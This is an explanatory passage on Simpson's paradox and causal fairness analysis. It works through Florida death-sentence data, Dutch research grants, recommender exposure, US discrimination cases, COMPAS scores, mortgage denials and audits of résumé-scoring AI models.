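| **Whole state, 1976–87** | | |
| White victim | 227 / 4,645 (4.9%) | 92 / 731 (12.6%) |
| Black victim | 9 / 264 (3.4%) | 36 / 4,428 (0.8%) |
| All | 239 / 4,932 (4.8%) | 129 / 5,158 (2.5%) |

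In the earlier data, white defendants received death sentences slightly more often overall, but black defendants received them more often whether the victim was white or black. If both groups had the same mix of victims, the rates would be 8.3% for white defendants and 13.5% for black defendants. The reversal is strict but fragile, because a single death sentence among the nine white defendants with black victims would have raised their rate to 11%, above the 5.8% for black defendants. Radelet did not find the effect of the defendant's race statistically significant, although a later critic thought him too cautious.

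The reversal occurs because most killers are of the same race as their victims, and courts rarely imposed the death penalty when the victim was black. In the statewide data, 5.9% of cases with a white victim ended in a death sentence, compared with 1.0% of those with a black victim. The pooled figures are therefore not proof that Florida treated black defendants leniently, because they reflect how rarely it sentenced people to death for killing black people.

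The victim's race therefore plays a different role here from the choice of department at Berkeley. A university can argue that a department with few places must reject more applicants, but nobody could defend a lighter sentence on the grounds of the victim's race. Holding the victim's race constant reveals a second gap, between victims of different races, and does not excuse the gap between defendants.

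The reversal is only partial in the larger data set, because white suspects were still more likely than black suspects to be sentenced to death when the victim was black. But standardising the statewide rates to a common mix of victims does change their order. The rate for white suspects falls from 4.8% to 4.2%, while the rate for black suspects rises from 2.5% to 7.1%.

Splitting the cases further weakens this result. Police had recorded another felony, such as robbery or rape, in about 63% of the cases where a black suspect had killed a white person, but in only 17% of those where a white suspect had. Among felony killings of white people, the death-sentence rates were 18.3% for black suspects and 15.0% for white suspects, a much smaller gap than the 12.6% and 4.9% for all killings of white people. When Radelet and Pierce held eight factors constant, including the number of victims and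 whether the killer was a stranger, the suspect's race no longer had a significant effect. The victim's race still did, with the odds of a death sentence 3.4 times as high if the victim was white.

The classification of a killing as a felony could itself reflect bias. In an earlier study of 1,017 Florida cases, Radelet and Pierce found 92 in which court records classified the killing as more serious than the police had. Prosecutors were most likely to upgrade a case when a black person was accused of killing a white person. The 1991 study used the police classification, which avoids any bias in prosecutors' upgrades but not any bias among the police.

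Statistics courses often use a smaller Florida table in which the racial gap reverses completely when cases are split by the victim's race. The documentation of the *death.penalty* data set describes it as 674 homicide trials from 1976 to 1987. Radelet and Pierce's paper reports the same number of cases for multiple murders, so the table probably covers only those. In that subset, 11.0% of white suspects and 7.9% of black suspects were sentenced to death. The rates were 11.3% and 22.9% when the victims were white, and zero and 2.8% when the victims were black. The textbook reversal therefore seems to come from about 7% of the killings in the study.

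### Research grants in the Netherlands

In 2015, the psychologists Romy van der Lee and Naomi Ellemers reported that women were less likely than men to win a Veni grant, which the Dutch research council NWO awards to researchers who have recently completed a doctorate. Over three years, 17.7% of men's applications and 14.9% of women's succeeded. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 0.045. (Albers (2015), in *Dutch research funding, gender bias, and Simpson's paradox*, gives the women's rate as 14.4%, but only 14.9% fits this probability.)

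The statistician Casper Albers objected that women more often applied in fields with low success rates, such as the medical and social sciences, according to Physics Today's *Controversial Dutch study shows women continue to face gender bias in academia*. The counts that van der Lee and Ellemers published for each discipline show how much this mattered:

| Discipline | Men funded / applied | Women funded / applied | Men's rate | Women's rate |
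|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical sciences | 22 / 83 | 10 / 39 | 26.5% | 25.6% |
| Physical sciences | 26 / 135 | 9 / 39 | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Physics | 18 / 67 | 2 / 9 | 26.9% | 22.2% |
| Humanities | 33 / 230 | 32 / 166 | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| Technical sciences | 30 / 189 | 13 / 62 | 15.9% | 21.0% |
| Interdisciplinary | 12 / 105 | 17 / 78 | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| Earth and life sciences | 38 / 156 | 18 / 126 | 24.4% | 14.3% |
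| Social sciences | 65 / 425 | 47 / 409 | 15.3% | 11.5% |
| Medical sciences | 46 / 245 | 29 / 260 | 18.8% | 11.2% |
| All | 290 / 1,635 | 177 / 1,188 | 17.7% | 14.9% |

The method Bickel and colleagues used for Berkeley gives an expected 189 successful women, 12 more than actually succeeded. If we ignore disciplines, the expected number is 197, or 20 more than succeeded. A shortfall of 12 or more, for either sex, would occur by chance about one time in five. Splitting the data by discipline therefore explains part of the gap and leaves a remainder too small to distinguish from chance, though it does not show that the remainder is zero.

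In *Reply to Volker and Steenbeek*, van der Lee and Ellemers accepted that the overall effect of gender was no longer significant after adjusting for discipline. But they found that the gender gap varied between disciplines more than chance would easily explain (P = 0.025). Women did worse mainly in the disciplines where they made up a large share of applicants. In the last three disciplines in the table, 18.0% of men and 11.8% of women succeeded, compared with 17.4% of men and 21.1% of women in the other six. Pooling the disciplines lets these opposite gaps offset each other.

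This is a fair objection to relying on an average, but grouping disciplines after seeing their results exaggerates the contrast. The fields in each group also have little in common except the direction of the gap. Beate Volker and Wouter Steenbeek, whose criticism prompted the reply, argued that the original effect might disappear after a correction for multiple tests, since its p-value of 0.045 was only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

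Van der Lee and Ellemers also pointed out that reviewers rated men's and women's proposals equally but rated women lower as researchers, which Simpson's paradox does not explain. The lower ratings could reflect bias by the reviewers or differences in the applicants' records, which earlier bias may have influenced.

Pooling decisions across years can hide a change, just as pooling across disciplines can hide a difference. *Gender differences in Dutch research funding over time* (Albers, van der Molen and Bol, 2024) analyses Veni grants from 2012 to 2021, when NWO introduced training on implicit bias and revised the wording of its calls. Over the whole period, 15.1% of women and 14.2% of men succeeded, which suggests little difference. But in the social sciences and humanities, the paper's model puts the success rates at 10% for women and 15% for men in 2012, and at about 14% for women and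 10% for men by 2020. Albers and colleagues do not claim that bias caused either gap, since the people who apply may also have changed.

Traag, in *We found no gender differences in research funding rates*, describes a comparison of 43 programmes run by eight funders, with more than 70,000 applicants, in which men and women had equal chances of success. The research institute RoRI warns that equal rates can still conceal bias, because controls such as past publications may reflect earlier inequalities. Discipline may also reflect such inequalities. *Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates* (James, Buelow and colleagues, 2024) indicates that men in those disciplines fare worse as well. If funders value a field less because many women work in it, comparing applicants only within fields will miss the effect.

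### Recommendations by user or in total

Recommender systems decide which videos, products or comments each user sees first. An auditor can check whether these systems treat creators fairly by comparing groups of creators separately for each user or across all users together. The comparison usually includes only relevant items, meaning those the user would have liked. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two methods can give opposite results.

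In their example, items from a blue group and an orange group compete for places in two users' lists. The following positions, where 1 is the top of a list of eight, produce the averages they report:

| | Blue items' positions | Orange items' positions | Blue average | Orange average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 1 | 2, 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Casual user | 6, 7 | 8 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Both users | | | 4.7 | 4.3 |

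Orange items rank lower than blue ones for each user but higher on average. The system has little data on the casual user and ranks the items that person would like near the bottom, and most of those items are blue.

Prost and colleagues prove that the gap across all users has two parts. For each user, let C₀ and C₁ be the number of relevant items from the two groups, and let N be the share of all items that are not relevant:

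```
total gap  =  sum over users of

     Z × C₀ × C₁ / (C₀ + C₁)  ×  gap between groups for this user

  +  ( C₁ / sum of C₁  −  C₀ / sum of C₀ )  ×  N  ×  performance

Z            =  1 / sum of C₁  +  1 / sum of C₀

performance  =  average exposure of this user's relevant items
                − average exposure of the other items
```

The first part reflects how the system ranks the groups against each other for the same user. The second reflects which users each group appeals to. In the example, the first part puts orange items 1.33 places lower than blue ones and the second puts them 1.67 places higher, so overall they are a third of a place higher. Competition also affects the second part, because relevant items get less exposure on average when a user likes many of them.

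A company usually learns a user's opinion of only one or two of the items it could have shown, so it cannot compare several relevant items for the same user. Prost and colleagues instead weight each observation so that both groups have the same mix of users on chosen characteristics, such as activity and country. In 160 simulations, the total gap differed from the true gap within users by an average of four percentage points, and their estimate differed by 0.9 points.

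Prost and colleagues also applied the method to a real recommender system. One group's relevant items had less exposure than the other's in total but more after the weighting. They do not name the system or publish the size of the gaps, so outsiders cannot tell how important the reversal was. The result also depends on which user characteristics they chose to match.

A creator's income depends on total exposure, so the total gap matters even if every individual list is fair. Splitting the comparison by type of user helps identify the remedy. If the ranking favours one group of creators for the same user, the company should correct the ranking. If one group appeals mainly to casual users, the company is still partly responsible for the gap because its system performs poorly for those users, and it could improve their recommendations.

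### Jobs, stages and stores in US law

US employment law usually treats jobs separately. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, employers should assess adverse impact for each job. Title VII generally requires claimants to identify the particular practice that causes the impact, unless they can show that the employer's practices cannot be separated for analysis. Bommasani and colleagues argue that anyone applying the four-fifths rule to a vendor should test each position separately, since the rule's purpose is to identify discrimination by a single employer.

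The Supreme Court considered another kind of pooling in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency required employees to pass a written test before it would consider them for permanent promotion to supervisor. Black candidates failed more often, but the agency then promoted a larger share of those who had passed:

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
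| Passed the test | 26 / 48 (54%) | 206 / 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 / 26 (42%) | 35 / 206 (17%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, of all candidates | 11 / 48 (23%) | 35 / 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

The agency argued that the final result, or "bottom line", favoured black candidates. The court rejected this defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting some black candidates does not compensate others whom an unjustified test has excluded. The dissenting justices replied that disparate impact is a claim about a group, so courts should judge it by the group's final result. They also feared that employers would abandon tests or adopt quotas.

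The majority's reasoning is stronger when the test is a poor measure of ability, because the people it excludes have lost their chance for no good reason. The reasoning is also relevant to the pymetrics study, because an employer cannot use balanced final hires to defend an unjustified recommendation model that keeps people from being considered. Missing data on final hires would matter more if employers treated the recommendation as one consideration among several. *Teal* concerned stages of selection for one job, but the argument is at least as strong for separate jobs, because a rejected applicant gains nothing when another employer recommends somebody else.

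The outcome of *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) depended on whether men and women were compared by region or by store. About 1.5 million women wanted to sue together over pay and promotions, which Wal-Mart largely left to local managers. To sue as a group, they had to show that their claims raised a common question. Their statistician found gaps between men and women in every region. Wal-Mart's expert compared pay store by store and reported no significant difference at about 90% of stores.

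A five-justice majority ruled against the women. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a few stores could produce a gap in a whole region. He added that even a gap in all 3,400 stores would not be enough without a common practice behind it, because each manager might have a different explanation. Four justices disagreed on this point because they considered Wal-Mart's policy of leaving decisions to managers a common practice. The court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated.

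Scalia's point about regions is arithmetically correct, but the store-level result is weak evidence of equal treatment. Suppose every store considers 50 men and 50 women for promotion and, because of bias, promotes on average 30% of the men and 20% of the women. An expert could truthfully report no statistically significant difference at about 80% of stores, even though all of them were biased.

An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing men and women within each store and then adding up the differences, as Bickel and colleagues did for Berkeley's departments. With 100 such stores, the combined gap would be far too large to attribute to chance. But this method could not have met Scalia's demand for a common practice, and it can miss biases that run in opposite directions.

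New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's rules let a vendor combine data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues read the official worked example as merging all data across positions and employers. An audit of pymetrics pooled this way would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for black applicants and would not have revealed the 82 positions. Pooling is another possible reason that nearly all posted audits report ratios above 0.8.

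Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact by position. This level is better for an applicant or an employer because people compete for a particular job. Someone who wants to know whether the games disadvantage black applicants in general should also combine the gaps across positions. A single vendor-wide ratio of pooled rates serves neither purpose well, because it mixes how the models treat applicants with where applicants apply.

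### Noise, multiple tests and duplicate reversals

Small groups produce extreme ratios by chance. If 30 black and 30 white people apply for a job, a model that recommends 55% of each group in the long run will still give the black applicants an impact ratio below 0.8 about one time in six. This is why Bommasani and colleagues also required statistical significance.

Significance alone is not enough when someone tests hundreds of positions. Even if all 772 positions were even-handed, about 20 would show a significant gap against black applicants compared with one other group chosen in advance. Always comparing them with the group that happened to do best would add more false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the m tests from the smallest p-value to the largest, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if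 there were no real gap:

```
flag the k smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which

     the k-th smallest p-value  ≤  0.05 × k / m
```

The correction aims to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the results it flags, on average. If it flags 100 of 1,000 tests, for example, the weakest of them must have a p-value no higher than 0.005. The correction removed 40 of the 46 positions with an apparent adverse impact on Hispanic applicants and 13 of the 17 for white applicants, but only 54 of the 136 for black applicants. The evidence of adverse impact on black applicants is therefore much less likely than the evidence for the other two groups to result from testing many positions.

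Employers may still have treated black applicants unfairly in some of the 54 positions, because a stricter test also misses more real gaps. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since an agency can choose which employers to investigate. That is reasonable if the agency treats the results as leads. A worker who already suspected one position would not need to correct for the hundreds of others, but an investigator who found it by searching all of them would.

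Searching also exaggerates the gaps it finds, because positions are more likely to cross the threshold when chance has widened their gap. The estimate of 11,513 lost recommendations at the 82 positions may therefore be somewhat high, and it leaves out any smaller gaps elsewhere.

The number of possible comparisons grows very quickly with the number of characteristics. For each of ten yes-or-no characteristics, an analyst can require "yes", require "no" or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to define a group. Many of these definitions pick out the same people. In *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox in Multidimensional Data*, Yang, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that between 20.3% and 47.8% of the reversals in the real data sets they examined were redundant.

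They distinguish three sources of duplication. Two descriptions may select the same records, as when everyone in a certain job also works in a certain city. Two factors may divide people the same way, such as a region's name and its code. Or two outcomes may be so closely related that they give the same rates. Their software groups these duplicates so that an analyst sees each pattern once.

Removing duplicates does not make the remaining reversals reliable. Yang and colleagues illustrate their method with Irish loans, where lenders approved 22.2% of applications to pay for moving and 20.0% of those for a house. House loans had the higher approval rate in every region except Leinster, where both rates were 50%. But the rates for moving loans in the other regions were 25%, 14.3%, zero and zero. The first two could come from one approval in four applications and one in seven, so the reversal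 may depend on a few loans.

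## Can the causal structure be known well enough?

Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects requires a causal diagram, and Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis showed how much one missing factor can matter. Supporters of the path-by-path view believe researchers can justify a diagram well enough to measure these effects in real records, but sceptics doubt it.

### What has to be true

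*Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) lists the conditions that analysts typically need. For a lender, with credit score as the mediator, they are:

- Nothing unrecorded is a common cause of applicants' race and the lender's decision.
- Nothing unrecorded is a common cause of race and credit score.
- Nothing unrecorded is a common cause of credit score and the decision.
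- Race does not influence any common cause of credit score and the decision, even a recorded one.

Few things influence a person's race, so the conditions about credit score and the decision are usually the hardest to meet. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) adds the condition that one person's group must not affect another person's mediator or outcome. This condition fails when people compete for a fixed number of places.

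Suppose 400 white and 400 black people apply for loans, and half of each group come from wealthy families. Family wealth raises credit scores and also makes the lender more willing to lend, but the analyst has no record of it.

| | White: approved / applied | White rate | Black: approved / applied | Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, wealthy family | 162 / 180 | 90% | 68 / 80 | 85% |
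| High score, other family | 48 / 120 | 40% | 7 / 20 | 35% |
| High score, all | 210 / 300 | 70% | 75 / 100 | 75% |
| Low score, wealthy family | 14 / 20 | 70% | 78 / 120 | 65% |
| Low score, other family | 16 / 80 | 20% | 27 / 180 | 15% |
| Low score, all | 30 / 100 | 30% | 105 / 300 | 35% |
| Everyone | 240 / 400 | 60% | 180 / 400 | 45% |

Among people with the same score and family background, black applicants' approval rate is five points lower. An analyst who sees scores but not family background finds a five-point lead for black applicants at each score. Black applicants find it harder to get a high score, so those who have one are more likely to come from wealthy families (80%, compared with 60% of white high scorers). Black low scorers are also more likely to come from wealthy families than white low scorers. The analyst would split the 15-point gap into a direct effect of +5 and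 an indirect effect of −20, when the true effects are −5 and −10.

A hidden factor linked to sex or race can cause a similar problem. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine two firms that rate job candidates. One firm adds a point for candidates of one sex, but a hidden factor such as age offsets it, so men and women with the same test score get the same average rating. The other firm ignores sex, but hidden factors make the average ratings of men and women with the same test score differ by a point.

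An estimate of a direct effect also depends on which mediators are included. In 2018 data on US government employees, men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. Plečko and Bareinboim estimated a direct effect of $9,980, give or take $1,049, and took it as evidence of disparate treatment. Their mediators were family status, education and information about people's work. As in Hu's example about wages, the $9,980 includes the effect of any other mediator.

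### Two diagrams for the same risk scores

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high-risk. The Florida records behind that report became a standard test for fairness methods.

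In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) compared the effects of race on the score with its effects on actual reoffending within two years. They treated age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, earlier adult offences and the current charge as mediators. Race had a statistically significant direct effect on the score but not on reoffending. Its indirect effect was smaller on the score than on reoffending. On this analysis, the score added a racial gap that the outcome could not justify. However, the company's inputs are not public, so the apparent direct effect may run through an input missing from the records.

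They also found that turning a score into a yes-or-no decision contributed to the gap along every path. In their invented example, a company used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. If an algorithm learns these rates and accepts everyone with at least a 50% chance of being hired, it will hire every man and no women.

A year later, in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) reached a different conclusion from the same Florida data. They used an algorithm to work out which causal diagrams fit the records, then ruled out some arrows using background knowledge. In the resulting diagram, no causal path leads from race to the score, either directly or through criminal record. The 25-point gap between the shares of black defendants and other defendants with high scores therefore counts as entirely spurious.

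The studies grouped defendants differently, and Rho and colleagues reduced every variable to two values, which may have hidden some links. But their diagram is hard to reconcile with the evidence on policing. If officers stop and arrest some people because of their race, race influences criminal records. Rho and colleagues themselves argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair, because nobody knows everything on the spurious paths.

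### A range in place of a number

Rho and colleagues' main contribution is a method for causal diagrams with hidden common causes. Such a diagram is often consistent with many values of an effect, and partial identification means calculating their range.

The method sorts people into a limited number of hidden types, each with its own pattern of responses. Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number is enough to reproduce any data and any one fairness measure. With four yes-or-no variables, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 types are enough. A program then draws thousands of models that fit the records, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 people, the ranges contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

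For the COMPAS data, the contributions to each gap in the share of people with high scores were, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Raw gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants and others | +25 | 0 | 0 | +23 to +28 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | −20 | −45 to −3 | −11 to −4 | −26 to +32 |
| Men and women | +6 | 0 | −2 to +17 | −13 to +15 |

The zeros come from the diagram, and they explain why the range for race is so narrow. Once the diagram rules out direct and indirect effects, the spurious effect must equal the raw gap, so the only uncertainty left is sampling error. The ranges for age are more typical of what such records can show. They suggest that being older directly lowers the score, but they don't show whether it does so by three points or 45.

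The percentages also need care because, when the data cannot distinguish between two models, how often each appears depends partly on how the program draws them. For the worst case, Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest values instead.

### Mortgage denials in New York

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) argues that the usual conditions fail in lending. Mortgage records don't measure inherited wealth, neighbourhood disinvestment or employer discrimination, all of which can affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision.

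The study covers 89,465 applications for home loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. After adjustment for neighbourhood, the estimated gap was 7.9 percentage points:

| Path from race to denial | Points |
|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 (95% interval 0.1 to 3.6) |
| Indirect, through finances | 6.1 (95% interval 4.1 to 8.0) |
| – debt relative to income | 2.4 |
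| – credit score | 1.6 |
| – income | 1.4 |
| – loan relative to property value | 0.7 |

Rajamanickam's solution is to estimate interventional effects. The usual direct effect, called the natural direct effect, is defined by giving each black applicant the finances they would have had if white. An interventional effect instead uses finances drawn at random from those of white applicants in similar neighbourhoods.

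*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that when race affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, interventional effects can be calculated without further assumptions but natural effects cannot, even if that cause is recorded. However, according to *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026), the direct and indirect interventional effects no longer add up to the ordinary total effect.

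But Rajamanickam also claims that interventional effects allow for unrecorded common causes of finances and denial. *Nonparametric causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventional (in)direct effects* (2020) assumes there are no such causes, as does *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*. The invented lender shows why this assumption is needed. It meets all of Rajamanickam's conditions, because family wealth is equally common in both groups. Yet the study's formula would show a five-point advantage for black applicants when the true interventional effect is a five-point penalty. So the study is wrong to call the 1.9 points a guaranteed minimum for direct discrimination.

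The study also had to estimate credit scores, because the public records don't contain any. It used interest rates for approved loans and lenders' stated reasons for denials, so its estimates of a supposed cause of the decision depended partly on the decision itself. Financial differences probably do explain much of the gap, since the black applicants' average income was $143,600 and the white applicants' was $204,500. But the study's estimate of exactly how much they explain is unreliable.

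The study does include a sensitivity analysis, which asks how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the result. Its measure is the E-value. If the direct effect multiplies the risk of denial by RR, then

```
E-value  =  RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

         =  1.2 + √( 1.2 × 0.2 )   ≈   1.7
```

A hidden factor that was about 1.7 times as common among black applicants and multiplied the risk of denial by about the same amount could explain the whole direct effect. Rajamanickam regards values well above 2 as robust, so the result falls short of the study's own standard for robustness. At the lower end of the 95% interval, ratios of only about 1.1 would be enough. An applicant's real credit score could plausibly have that much influence.

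Sensitivity analysis is often more useful than reporting the widest possible range, because people can use it to debate whether a hidden factor of a given strength is realistic, though it can't show whether such a factor exists.

### Résumés built to fit a diagram

Researchers can rule out hidden common causes by creating the records themselves. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations to test AI models that score job applicants. They took the mix of sex, race, age, education and state of residence from US census data, estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey, and drew names from official records. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé, so nothing outside the profile could systematically influence both a résumé's contents and its score.

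Yu and colleagues split the indirect effect into a part that runs through education and experience, which they treat as job-relevant qualifications, and a part that runs through name and state, which they treat as demographic proxies. Because the result can depend on which set of mediators changes first, they average over both orders.

They tested 120 combinations of occupation, model, résumé format and protected attribute. Some of the résumés were plain text and others were images, with or without a photo. The main patterns were:

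| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé did not state or show the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancelled out | 6 of 120 |

An audit of average scores would have missed the six cases in which the effects cancelled out. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in eight of 20 comparisons. The six cases with an effect only through qualifications and the six with an effect only through proxies are weaker evidence, because a 95% interval excludes zero by chance in about one of every 20 tests, or six of 120.

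The 49 direct effects are puzzling because a model that reads only text can't respond to an applicant's sex except through something in the text. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred sex from clues such as names and used it in scoring. But in their diagram, an effect that runs through a name is a proxy effect rather than a direct one. They also merged the values of variables with many categories, so the direct effect may include some of what a particular name signals. They leave testing whether their method recovers a bias of known size to future work.

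The labels are also open to dispute. Yu and colleagues call their division "one plausible operationalization" and say that whether a path is fair depends on law and context. They count education as a legitimate qualification even if unequal schooling shaped it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts are weak evidence about the systems employers could use now.

### Reports written by software

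*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents FairMind, a program that calculates direct, indirect and spurious effects and passes them to a language model, which writes a report. The user only has to say which variables are the protected attribute, the outcome, the confounders and the mediators.

Keeping the arithmetic away from the language model is sensible. When Berarducci and colleagues gave a model the raw records of 395 students, it miscalculated the total effect and misjudged the role of the mediator. But correct arithmetic doesn't help if the user puts a variable in the wrong group, as their own analyses of the Adult income data show:

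| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | education | relationship, native country |
| Mediators | hours | hours, occupation |
| Gap between men and women | 19 points | 17 points |
| Direct effect | 16 points | −0.5 points |
| Spurious effect | not stated | 17 points |

Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second analysis that there is no substantial discrimination and that "relationship" accounts for the gap. But whether someone is recorded as a "husband" or a "wife" depends on their sex, so "relationship" cannot be a confounder. The same paper treats "relationship" as a mediator in another example, about race.

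The second analysis also lacks overlap. Its formula requires an estimate of how much women who are husbands earn, but the records contain hardly any such women. Where there are no data, the program defaults to a 50% chance of a high income. The near-zero effect of sex may therefore be largely due to this default.

Berarducci and colleagues suggest that future versions could sort variables into confounders and mediators automatically. The COMPAS case shows that a diagram learned from records can be implausible, and a fluent report would make such a mistake harder to notice.

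### What changing a name can show

Experiments that change only the name on a résumé avoid many of these difficulties. Because the researchers assign names at random, no hidden factor can influence both the name and the quality of the application. If callbacks differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference. The researchers don't need to know how race affected anyone's schooling or career. Auditors can test an algorithm the same way by scoring each résumé under two different names.

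People usually call the effect of the name a direct effect of race. *PopResume* would count it as an effect through a proxy, but that label does not make the treatment any fairer.

Name experiments cannot measure race's indirect effects through school, grades and experience, because they give both applicants the same ones. They can also miss rules that apply to everyone but burden one group. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* gives the example of an employer who bans afros and other high-volume hairstyles. Changing the name on an application would not reveal the burden this ban places on black employees.

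To measure the indirect effect of race, a researcher has to decide what else would have been different if the person's race had been different. Hullman quotes an example from Hu about Jamal, a black pupil at Pomona High School with a grade average of 3.7. His white counterpart, Greg, could attend the same school and have the same average. Greg could instead have a 3.9 there, to reflect the gap between the school's black and white pupils, or a 3.82 at a nearby school with more white pupils. An experiment that changes only the name uses the first version of Greg. An analyst of indirect effects has to choose one of the other two and defend that choice.

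Even the facts in such an example can be wrong. Hu describes Pomona as predominantly black and the nearby school as predominantly white, but according to US News figures quoted by another commenter, most pupils at both schools are Hispanic.

### Whether anyone can do without a diagram

Hullman's post reports a broader criticism by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. He accepts that causal methods bring conceptual clarity to machine learning, but argues that they require assumptions researchers usually cannot support when they have many variables and no experiment. In Hullman's words, "we're often still left with some really hard social science problem". For example, an arrow from race to neighbourhood is a claim about housing markets and history, and a computer scientist cannot settle it by choosing a template.

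Defenders reply that every choice of controls depends on similar assumptions, which are harder to see without a causal diagram. Anyone who clears Berkeley's committees because admission rates were similar within departments assumes that no hidden factor influenced both where people applied and whether they got in. Blaming the committees for the whole campus-wide gap requires assuming that nothing else caused it.

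The reply is right about claims that an institution caused a gap. It does not apply when someone reports a raw gap only to describe who received what, because that description needs no causal assumptions. The reply also does not show that any particular causal diagram is correct. Stating an assumption openly lets others challenge it, but a court or regulator still needs evidence that it is true.

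Analysts can at least calculate the effects under every causal diagram that informed people might defend. If the direct effect has the same sign under all of them, the disagreement about the diagram matters less. If it ranges from a large penalty to almost nothing, as it did in the Adult data, analysts need evidence about the disputed arrows before they can say how much discrimination the records show.
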